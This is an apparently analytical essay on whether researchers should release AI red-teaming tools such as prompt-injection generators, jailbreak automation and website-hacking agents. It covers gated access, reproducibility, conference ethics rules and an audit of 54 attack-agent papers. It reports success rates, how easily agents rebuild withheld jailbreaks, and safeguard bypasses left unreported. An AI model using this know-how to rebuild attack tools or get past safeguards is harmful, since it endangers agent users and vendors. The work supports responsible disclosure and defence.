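Four teams recently released some parts of their work and restricted others. Only one of the four projects, AgentRedBench, is devoted to prompt injection. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gets coding agents to write or run harmful code, mostly at the request of a malicious user, so it is closer to a safeguard bypass than to prompt injection. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates safeguard bypasses against chat models. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) studies a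 different kind of tool, AI agents that break into practice websites.

| Team | Open to everyone | Restricted or withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Code and data, with exceptions | The full set of successful prompts and the tool's memory of past attacks | These could help misuse most directly |
| Dingeto and Leeney | Code, descriptions of the connected services, the defence model | 215 test scenarios; maintainers review each submission, run it and return mainly totals | Keeps the scenarios out of training data, and lets maintainers look for signs of misuse |
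| Zymet and colleagues | The method, in the paper | They advise others to share generated attacks only with verified safety researchers, and to check institutional affiliation before sharing trained weights | Keeps the method for controlled testing |
| Dhakal and colleagues | Test code, prompts, a table of 1,456 attempts, two redacted logs | The full raw logs | Avoids spreading attack texts that readers don't need |

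Withholding one part of a tool protects little if people can quickly recreate it from the parts that are released. RedCodeAgent's memory, for example, starts empty and fills up as the tool runs. Guo and colleagues found that the tool needed a memory to work well, but that filling it in advance made little difference. Withholding the filled memory would therefore do little to hinder someone who has the code. PIMiner's library mattered much more, since it also made an older attack program far more successful. A team can check how much its own stored attacks matter by running its tool with and without them.

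The trained part of Zymet and colleagues' tool is also easy to replace. Its basic form is 2,201 numbers, which the team trained on a public collection of harmful requests and tactics in 10 to 12 hours on seven to ten graphics processors. A check on affiliation would delay a capable attacker by about half a day of computing, and one approved user could leak the numbers in an email. Restricting the generated attacks makes more sense than restricting these numbers. One run produced 5,673 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts against a small open model, and a stranger could try those attacks on other models without any computing of their own.

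Anyone can roughly reproduce the logs that Dhakal and colleagues withheld, because the agents and the practice websites are publicly available. One pass through all 104 websites with the strongest model they used cost $69.53. Withholding the logs therefore does little to stop attackers and little harm to science.

*AgentRedBench* has open code that already lets others write scenarios and generate attacks on them. Keeping the original scenarios closed mainly protects the benchmark's scores, as Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge. If the scenarios ended up in a model's training data, a good score might only show that the model had memorised them.

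*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) has a better-designed plan for releasing a prompt-injection tool. It makes the benchmark, the scoring rules and the test program public. Verified researchers can apply for the instructions that drive the tool, its stored strategies, its logs and its payloads. Credentials and records of real users stay private permanently. Outsiders can test their own attacks and defences under the same conditions without getting the part that writes attacks or the attacks it wrote. How well the plan works depends on how much the paper's appendix reveals, because the appendix prints excerpts from the restricted instructions.

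A team can also publish code with the dangerous part removed. *Whetstones* (2026), which studies adaptive malware rather than attack tools against AI agents, describes such a version in preparation. It will include the full procedure for generating and selecting variants but omit the code that would make them usable as weapons. Anyone who wanted that code would have to rewrite it, instead of just turning it back on as they could if it were only disabled.

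### Reproducibility when the tool is missing

Withholding a tool makes it harder for others to check the research. The USENIX Security 2026 symposium required authors to share their artefacts (code, data and similar materials) when they submitted a paper, and reviewers used the artefacts to judge the work. Authors who left something out had to explain why in an appendix. One accepted reason was "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

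Authors who don't share their artefacts publicly and permanently face immediate rejection under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a separate page on the conference's artefact site that mentions no exceptions. The call for papers is more specific, so a careful author would follow it, but someone worried about rejection might release a dangerous tool anyway.

The exception assumes that a defence will eventually be deployed, which may never fully happen with prompt injection, so authors should name a date or a test result that would end the delay. The call also makes it a condition of acceptance that anything provided at submission stays publicly available. Read literally, this means a team can't show reviewers a dangerous tool without agreeing to keep it public. A conference could fix this by letting reviewers test a tool in confidence, since they already have to keep submissions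 confidential.

USENIX gives authors some control over timing. Papers from the first of its two submission rounds normally appeared after 15 January 2026, but authors could ask for an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August. An embargo could therefore last about seven months, more than twice the 90 days customarily allowed for repairing a flaw.

Even without the central artefact, reviewers can use a table of every attempt to recalculate the main figures and see how much results vary. In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, the coding agent Codex solved 70 websites in each of two passes with GPT-5. It solved 59 websites both times and 81 different websites in all (70 + 70 − 59). The two totals alone would not show how often the result changed between passes.

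Readers cannot tell from a table whether each success was real. Dhakal and colleagues planted a fresh random string in each website and counted a success only if the agent retrieved it, so their successes are hard to dispute. The problem is much greater when another model judges success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran 225 automated attempts to bypass Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards. A judging model counted 40% as successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often classified neatly structured refusals as compliance. Reviewers could not have discovered this error from the judge's verdicts alone.

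They therefore need to see some of the underlying text. Authors can provide it in redacted logs, but they may pick their clearest successes. A better method is for reviewers to choose rows from the table at random and ask for those logs. Authors can also use an outside measure of strength. *Whetstones*, for example, bases its claims about the withheld malware on tests against commercial detection products. If even the outcomes are sensitive, a team can release them in anonymised form with the analysis, as *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) does. Readers can then rerun the statistical analysis, but they have to trust the data.

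Without the tool, reviewers can't find out whether it would beat a rival tool given the same effort, or whether it will work on next year's models. Authors who withhold the code should make weaker claims on these points, or let an outside team run the tool under supervision.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Withholding code also has to prevent enough harm to justify the loss of reproducibility, and it protects little if people can rebuild the tool from the paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild 30 published safeguard bypasses for chat models from the papers describing them. One agent planned the program, another wrote it and a third checked it against the plan. The process took 28 minutes on average, and overall the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the papers had reported.

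For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original code. The other eight are a better test of withholding code because the agents had only the paper. For those eight, the average published success rate was 90.0% and the average for the rebuilt attacks was 85.6%, so keeping the code private would have denied an attacker very little.

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues gives more support to withholding code. They rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code, and having the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. It added only about five percentage points for two of the attacks, but 49 for the one that needed the longest program. The average probably overstates what code usually adds, because the team chose some of the five attacks because their rebuilt versions had outperformed the published results by the most.

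Neither experiment included tools that hijack agents. These tools tend to be complicated, with a simulated mailbox, a scorer and sometimes a memory that all have to work together, so withholding their code may gain more time than withholding a simple jailbreak. But many safeguard bypasses consist largely of instruction templates, which Fang and colleagues told their planning agent to copy from the paper word for word. A team that prints its generator's full instructions in an appendix may have given away the part that is hardest to recreate, in which case withholding the code is unlikely to gain much time.

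Safety training does not reliably stop coding assistants from rebuilding attacks. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a commercial coding agent repeatedly rebuilt an attack on chat models without refusing, and its versions worked about as well as the researchers' own or better.

An attacker may not need a specialised tool. Dhakal and colleagues compared the performance of Codex, without any special hacking software, with the published scores of two tools built to break into websites.

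| Model | Codex alone | Purpose-built tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | not compared |

The purpose-built tools added about ten and five points, both less than the gain from moving Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The comparison is imperfect because Dhakal and colleagues did not run the specialised tools themselves and budgets differed, but it suggests that the protection gained by withholding code can disappear when a new model comes out.

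Code matters more to an attacker with a weak model. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model inside a hand-built system that searches software for flaws. The system found all nine flaws planted in a test program, but the model could not trigger any of them without the hand-built parts. They had refined the system against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other programs. The gap still shows how much such an attacker could gain from published code. Riegler and colleagues doubt that withholding code would hinder state-backed groups or organised criminals, who can hire people to build their own.

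### Who gets through a gate

A gated release is meant to give the tool to defenders without giving it to everyone, so its effect depends on who qualifies. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) withholds the code for its attack and offers it to "qualified researchers" with a legitimate research purpose. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) publishes its code but gives its collection of 1,554 prompts only to "bona fide researchers" who request it. These terms are broad, so much of the decision about who qualifies is left to the person reviewing the application.

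The affiliation check that Zymet and colleagues recommend is easier to apply consistently, but it would turn away an independent researcher with a long record of reporting flaws and might admit a criminal with a stolen university account. Someone at a little-known university may also wait longer than someone at a famous one because the reviewer doesn't recognise the name. Access restrictions probably hurt defenders with few resources most, since a large developer can build its own tool while it waits and a small operator can't. Riegler and colleagues also worry that AI companies may control who can independently test the companies' claims. They note that open test systems let more people do such testing, but also let more people attack.

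*AgentRedBench* handles part of this problem well by having its maintainers run each test on their own machines, so a small team doesn't have to build the test system or prove that it can keep the scenarios safe. But the team waits days for results and never sees the attack texts. It learns how often its agent failed and with which kinds of service, and can ask for the verdict on most individual scenarios, but it would struggle to work out why the agent failed.

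Restricting access also makes less sense when the material is already public. Every prompt in the *Validated Prompt Bank* comes from an earlier published benchmark, so restricting access to it mainly withholds how the prompts are sorted into requests for working malware and requests for security knowledge. That sorting could save a criminal some time, but the people most likely to want it are researchers testing whether models refuse the right requests.

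### Misuse after release

None of the four teams in the comparison measured misuse after release, and neither did Fang and colleagues or Riegler and colleagues. Their work therefore can't show whether open release leads to more attacks than gated release, or by how much. Criminals have clearly adopted ARTEX, an open tool, but it attacks ordinary networks rather than AI agents. Without a comparable gated tool, this one case also can't show what restricting access would have prevented.

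Many researchers nevertheless rely entirely on withholding. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out attacks, which are again different from tools that hijack agents. Half of the papers released their code or prompts. The other half withheld both and took no other concrete protective measure.

Researchers could roughly measure whether attackers use a released tool. Before release, they could list the tool's distinctive strategies, then search public sites for them at regular intervals, much as Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden instructions. A rise in those strategies, with no similar rise in others, would suggest that attackers were using the tool. The search would miss attacks in private mailboxes, and some of the strategies might spread through the paper instead of the code. Comparing several open and gated releases would help separate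 the effect of the code from that of the paper, but researchers would have to plan the comparison before release.

### A tool with half its targets repaired

Suppose a team has built a tool that writes prompt injections for shared documents. The team tested it on local copies of eight agents, hijacked each in about 60% of cases and reported the results to all the developers it could find. Ninety days later, four developers have shipped fixes that cut the rate to 5%. Two more expect to finish theirs in eight weeks. One has declined to act, and the last product no longer has a maintainer.

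The team first tests its draft by giving it to a coding agent in an isolated environment and asking for a working version of the tool. The rebuilt tool hijacks the unrepaired agents in 45% of cases, so the draft reveals most of what is needed to reproduce the tool. The team removes the generator's full instructions and the detailed examples, then repeats the test with a fresh agent. The tool rebuilt from the edited draft succeeds in 15% of cases, so withholding the code would now make a difference.

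The invented attack rates used earlier give a rough idea of how many attacks withholding the code would prevent. If the paper alone leads to three attacks a week on each exposed product, and releasing the code would raise this to ten, withholding it prevents 28 attacks a week across the four unrepaired products, or 224 over eight weeks. If somebody rebuilds the tool after three weeks and shares it, the eight-week total falls to 84.

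| When | What the team releases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Now, to everyone | The shortened paper, the defence, the test environment, a table of all attempts and a sample of redacted logs | Users learn which products are exposed, and others can check most of the results |
| Now, on application | The code and the stored strategies | Developers and operators can test their own agents |
| After eight weeks | Payloads that fail in a new test on all eight products and the main current models | Researchers can train filters on them at little risk to users |
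| Later, if a review supports it | The code, to everyone | Outsiders can repeat the work on new models |
| Never | Payloads that still work on the abandoned product, passwords, and any real person's data | No repair is coming for that product, and defenders can learn enough from a redacted example |

The team gives access to anyone who develops or operates an agent, whatever the size of their organisation, and accepts a record of reported flaws in place of an institutional address. It promises an answer within a week and publishes the number of applications and refusals, so that others can see how often it refuses access. It also publishes a hash of the code so that, if the code becomes public later, anyone can confirm that it is the version used for the paper's results.

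The hardest decision is when to release the code publicly. Two products are still exposed after eight weeks, and at the same rates a public release would add 14 attacks a week on their users. The developer that declined to act shouldn't be able to delay everything, so the paper appears now and names its product. Releasing the code as well would greatly increase the number of possible attackers while adding little to that warning.

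The team therefore schedules a review in six months instead of setting a release date. It will publish the code if hardly anyone still uses the two exposed products or if an equally effective tool is already public, because withholding the code would then protect almost nobody. Otherwise, people must still apply for access to the code, and the team will review the decision again after another six months.

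## Ethics review and what researchers report doing

When a team reviews whether to release its own tool, the review is not independent. University ethics boards, conference reviewers and conference ethics committees can provide an outside judgement, but for most attack tools the first outsider to consider the ethics is a reviewer reading the finished paper.

### Who can stop or change a study

| Who | When they look | What they can do | What they can miss |
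|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before the study | Refuse permission or demand changes | Risks to anyone who is not a human subject |
| Conference reviewers | After the authors submit a paper | Question the authors, flag the paper, argue for rejection | Problems outside their technical interests |
| Conference ethics committee | After a reviewer flags the paper | Question the authors, recommend changes or rejection | Papers that nobody flagged |
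| Conference chairs | At the end of reviewing | Accept or reject the paper | Harm the experiment has already done |

American ethics boards (institutional review boards) exist to protect human subjects. Federal rules define a human subject roughly as a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A tool that writes prompt injections for a simulated mailbox involves no such person, because the victim is invented and the agent is software, so a board that finds nothing to review is applying its rules correctly.

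A board that does review an attack tool will mostly consider the risks of the study itself. If volunteers help to attack an agent, for example, the board will look at how the researchers treat the volunteers. The federal rules tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, which would seem to include a criminal's later use of the tool.

Boards can also misjudge studies that do involve people. During peer review of the "hypocrite commits" study, which sent flawed changes to Linux, the researchers were advised to contact their university's board. According to Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the board decided that there were no human subjects, although the study had deceived the volunteers who check such changes. USENIX Security warns authors that boards may not understand security research well and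 that board approval does not replace an ethical analysis. Some researchers have no board, particularly outside the United States and in companies. One industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that their team got a review only because it was working with a university.

Three of the four leading security conferences have their own ethics committees: USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P). The fourth, ACM CCS, leaves ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues describe the usual process in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. After a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and send the authors questions through the submission website. The committee can recommend rejection, but the chairs decide. Occasionally they publish a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics on the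 first page, but people who read the preprint never see that statement.

This process depends on reviewers noticing a problem. One person interviewed by Hantke and colleagues suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Others wanted advice before starting a study, but two senior interviewees recalled that an earlier advice service had closed because few people used it. One reason may be that authors who most need advice do not realise that their work raises an ethical question.

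Late ethics review is a particular weakness with attack tools. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P both let authors post a preprint during peer review, so the code may be public months before an ethics committee sees it. Rejecting the paper at that point would not withdraw the tool.

### What the conferences require

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table shows their results for the leading four. "Conditional" means a conference only encouraged the item or required it for only some papers.

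| What a paper should contain | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A titled ethics section | required | required | conditional | conditional |
| An analysis of everyone affected | required | no rule | conditional | no rule |
| An analysis of benefits and harms | required | conditional | conditional | required |
| Steps to reduce harm | required | conditional | conditional | conditional |
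| Possible misuse | conditional | no rule | conditional | no rule |
| Any ethics board's decision | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Private disclosure of flaws | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |

All four conferences could reject a paper on ethical grounds, but the same word in the table can cover very different requirements. USENIX Security required authors to list the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and to explain separately their decisions to do the research and to publish it. IEEE S&P allowed the required section to consist of the word "None". CCS referred authors to the USENIX rules for details, and NDSS told them to anticipate and address the negative consequences of both the research and its publication.

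USENIX Security normally expected researchers to disclose vulnerabilities immediately, while IEEE strongly recommended disclosure before submission but required it only by the date for answering reviewers. In the second round for 2026, that date was 17 February, and final papers were due by 17 April for immediate publication. A developer warned on the last permitted day would therefore have had at most 59 days before the paper appeared, compared with the customary 90.

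For 2027, the two conferences moved in opposite directions. USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages one, and reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper. It expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. A tool that applies a familiar search method to a new type of agent could plausibly count as either established research or a new risk.

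IEEE S&P, by contrast, added a passage on new tools, including "new modes of attack". Authors should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use such a tool for harm. Another new passage covers tests on other people's live systems and lists wasted staff time and confused users among the harms. Authors must now complete an ethics field when they register a paper. They can still enter "None", but the conference encourages them to explain why. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, a smaller conference, acknowledges that it took or adapted the guidelines in its 2027 policy, *Ethics and Etiquette*, from IEEE S&P.

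The 2027 USENIX rules also let authors submit a tool for confidential review and state that they will not release it, which the 2026 rules did not clearly allow. Reviewers can therefore run an attack tool before judging the paper, even if the tool will not be published.

Many papers on attacks against agents appear at machine-learning conferences instead. AgentDojo, for example, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. USENIX Security accepts work on prompt injection only if it is relevant to the security of whole systems, so a paper that mainly improves an attack algorithm may have to be submitted elsewhere.

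The three main machine-learning conferences had lighter requirements as of 2025:

- NeurIPS required a checklist with questions on the paper's wider effects and on safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models. Authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason.
- ICML required a statement on the work's impact, but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight.
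- ICLR required authors to follow a code of ethics and encouraged an ethics statement without requiring one.

Unlike IEEE S&P, none of the three had a fixed deadline for warning developers. NeurIPS's question about safeguards comes closest to covering the decisions that matter for an attack tool, but it mentions data and models, not attack code, so an author could honestly consider it inapplicable.

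### The audit of 54 attack agents

Happe and Cito also examined whether researchers reported the precautions that these rules describe. They studied 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that attack computer systems, rather than on tools that hijack agents. They found 35 of the papers by filtering 215 results from Scopus, a database of academic literature. The other 19 were preprints that cited either of two early papers in the field, one of which Happe and Cito had written.

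Happe scored each paper on eleven topics drawn from the Menlo Report, the conference rules and Happe and Cito's own concern about future models. Happe discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the papers with the same instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

The table gives the number of papers at each level for nine of the topics. The standard for "explicit" varied by topic. For protecting the laboratory, a paper had to describe two independent precautions, and for weighing harms against benefits, it had to compare the two and state a decision.

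| Topic | Explicit | Partial | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | 4 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Effects of future models | 2 | 7 | 45 | 0 |
| Protection of the laboratory | 18 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Review by an ethics board | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
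| Disclosure of new flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | 0 |

Researchers reported precautions for their own experiments far more often than steps to protect the public. Most papers (91%) described at least one precaution, such as an isolated network or a person who approved each command, but these don't stop someone else from downloading the tool and running it without them. Only 7% of the papers gave defenders advice specific to attackers that use language models, and only 7% explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision.

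Researchers released the tool's code for 21 papers (39%) and printed the attack agent's instructions without the code in six more. For another four, they withheld the tool or restricted access to it for security reasons. They did not mention availability in the other 23.

Nine papers (17%) described bypassing a model's safeguards so that it would carry out attacks, and none reported the bypass to the model's developer. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a routine step in getting their tool to work rather than a finding. They trace the habit to the two early papers, including their own. Three papers described telling developers about dangerous abilities in their models, but none of the three reported a bypass.

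### How large the gap is

Researchers recognised dual use in 31 papers (57%) but reported a concrete mitigation in only eight (15%). Mitigation meant disclosing a flaw or bypass, restricting access for security reasons or giving defenders advice specific to language models.

The ratio depends heavily on this definition. If general advice such as tightening a system's settings also counts, the share of papers with a mitigation rises to 33% and the ratio falls below two to one. Happe and Cito also calculated a very generous upper limit by treating every unexplained failure to release code as a deliberate precaution, and every laboratory safeguard as a sign that the authors recognised the risk of misuse. On that count, researchers recognised the risk in 52 papers and acted on it in 38.

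The generous count gives researchers too much credit, because they may withhold code for commercial reasons or because they never tidied it up. The strict count may give them too little, because most of these agents automated well-known attacks, against which ordinary precautions do help. A ratio of about two to one may therefore be fairest.

Recognising the risk may also have made researchers more likely to act on it. Seven of the 31 papers that recognised dual use reported a concrete mitigation, compared with one of the other 23. Happe and Cito conclude that the difference "disappears" for concrete measures because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But with only eight papers reporting a mitigation, the test could easily miss a real difference.

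The audit is also limited to what researchers wrote, so a team that warned a developer but didn't mention it in the paper would count as having done nothing. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so they show how researchers behaved without them.

The results may not apply to tools that hijack AI agents. Disclosure did not apply in 53 of the 54 papers because the attack agents found no new flaws. A tool that hijacks commercial AI agents nearly always exposes a weakness in a vendor's product, so the researchers usually have a vendor to warn. They also have more opportunities to reduce the risk, and less excuse if they report no mitigation.

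### Ethics in security research as a whole

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined a much broader sample, all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024. Of these, 839 did not discuss ethics, though many presented mathematical proofs or new system designs, so the omission was not always a failing. Researchers discussed ethics in 102 of the 116 papers that involved human subjects (88%), the kind of study that university boards were already likely to review, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%).

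The paper's abstract reports a lack of discussion about balancing harms and benefits, but its results describe the topic as common and count 159 papers that discussed it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the 159 papers are about half of those that discussed ethics but only 14% of the whole sample. The count also includes papers that only assert that benefits outweigh harms, a much lower standard than the explicit weighing and decision that Happe and Cito looked for.

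Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers, who often described weighing ethical concerns carefully but not reporting this in their papers. Several had abandoned ideas because they could find no ethical way to test them. Such decisions prevent harm but produce no publication, so a study of published papers will tend to understate how often ethical concerns change research.

The interviewees had no common standard for the weighing. Many relied on instinct, experience or what an adviser had taught them. One complained of colleagues who insisted that the ethical rules were clear-cut, yet considered it wrong to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's national one. Most of the conferences recommend the Menlo Report, but the US Department of Homeland Security has marked it as archived and has not replaced it.

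Hantke and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA found that conferences were similarly inconsistent. They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Authors can therefore sometimes avoid an ethical objection by submitting elsewhere.

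Some of their interviewees thought that ethics review should minimise harm while taking account of a study's benefits. Others spoke only of avoiding harm, which may reflect a rights-based view. Two reviewers who agree on the facts about an attack tool could therefore give opposite recommendations.

A single ethics committee for all four conferences would make decisions more consistent. Interviewees rated the idea 4.0 out of 5 on average, but doubted that conferences with different management and tight schedules could share a committee. They rated adding outside ethics experts higher, at 4.6. USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, an arrangement two interviewees mentioned. Joint policies with separate committees seem more realistic, and would still make it harder for researchers to avoid an objection by submitting to another conference.

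### Whether the rules will reduce harm

Happe and Cito predict that the 2026 rules will produce more discussion of risks, but that researchers will still often recognise risks without reducing them. Authors can satisfy most of the requirements by listing the people affected and describing possible harms. An attack agent tested in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics board approval, and one that uses only known attacks reveals no new flaw to disclose. Authors can then release the code without doing anything to prevent its misuse.

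The USENIX rules for 2026 did slightly more than the prediction suggests, because they required authors to describe what they had done to reduce harm. But authors could list misuse as an unmitigated harm and publish anyway if reviewers accepted their reasons. Explaining openly why no developer was warned, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, gives developers no time to prepare.

Some authors seem to treat the requirement as a formality. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. A senior interviewee compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords. Happe and Cito see a precedent in machine learning, where an earlier study of NeurIPS impact statements found that a norm alone does not lead researchers to deal with harm.

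Defenders of the rules can reply that researchers change their conduct when a rule requires a specific act and a conference will reject papers over it. Disclosure is the best example. In the 2024 sample, 257 papers mentioned disclosing flaws, more than discussed the balance of harms and benefits. In the audit, the one paper with new flaws in ordinary software reported them to the vendors, while none of the nine with safeguard bypasses reported those. However, one paper is a tiny sample, and the contrast may be due to custom rather than conference rules, since security researchers have had customs for disclosing software flaws for decades but have no comparable custom for bypasses.

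Rejection changes what authors submit. When USENIX Security first required an ethics section, in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of first-round papers, mainly because the section was missing, according to Hantke and colleagues. Over the year, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. If those 245 were more than 20% of the first round, that round had fewer than 1,225 papers, so the second had more than 1,160 and a rejection rate of about 9% at most. Authors quickly learned to follow the rules, but the lower rejection rate does not show that their research became safer.

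More than half of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Paschal Amusuo admits to having often considered risks only when writing up the results. Amusuo says the new rules push researchers to consider risks at the planning stage, which can change the project itself. This is a supporter's view, since Amusuo helped write the guide to stakeholder analysis by Davis and colleagues, which is meant to help authors meet these rules. Still, a rule about discussion could plausibly prevent harm in this way, because a team that considers misuse early can still choose a less dangerous design.

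Reviewers can check some of what researchers did much more easily than how carefully they thought about ethics. One interviewee told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers cannot determine whether research was ethical, only whether authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". But a reviewer can ask for the date of a message to a developer, test a proposed defence or read a plan for restricting access. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders, and want researchers to report safeguard bypasses to model developers. These requirements would be harder to meet with copied text, although a conference would still have to decide what counts as enough.

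No study has compared the precautions in similar papers before and after the rules, but USENIX Security's rule changes make this possible. The conference did not require ethics sections in 2024, required them in 2025 and 2026, and will not require them in 2027. Researchers could score its papers on attack tools from all four years and compare them with papers from a conference whose rules changed less. If mitigation rose with the requirement and fell after it ended, the rule probably changed conduct. If only the amount of discussion rose and fell, Happe and Cito's prediction would be right.

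The comparison would need about 120 papers in each group, more than twice the 54 in their audit, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in concrete mitigation from 15% to 30%. One conference may not publish that many papers on attack tools in a year, so researchers would probably have to combine several conferences and include preprints of rejected papers. The preprints would also show whether authors whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds released their tools anyway.
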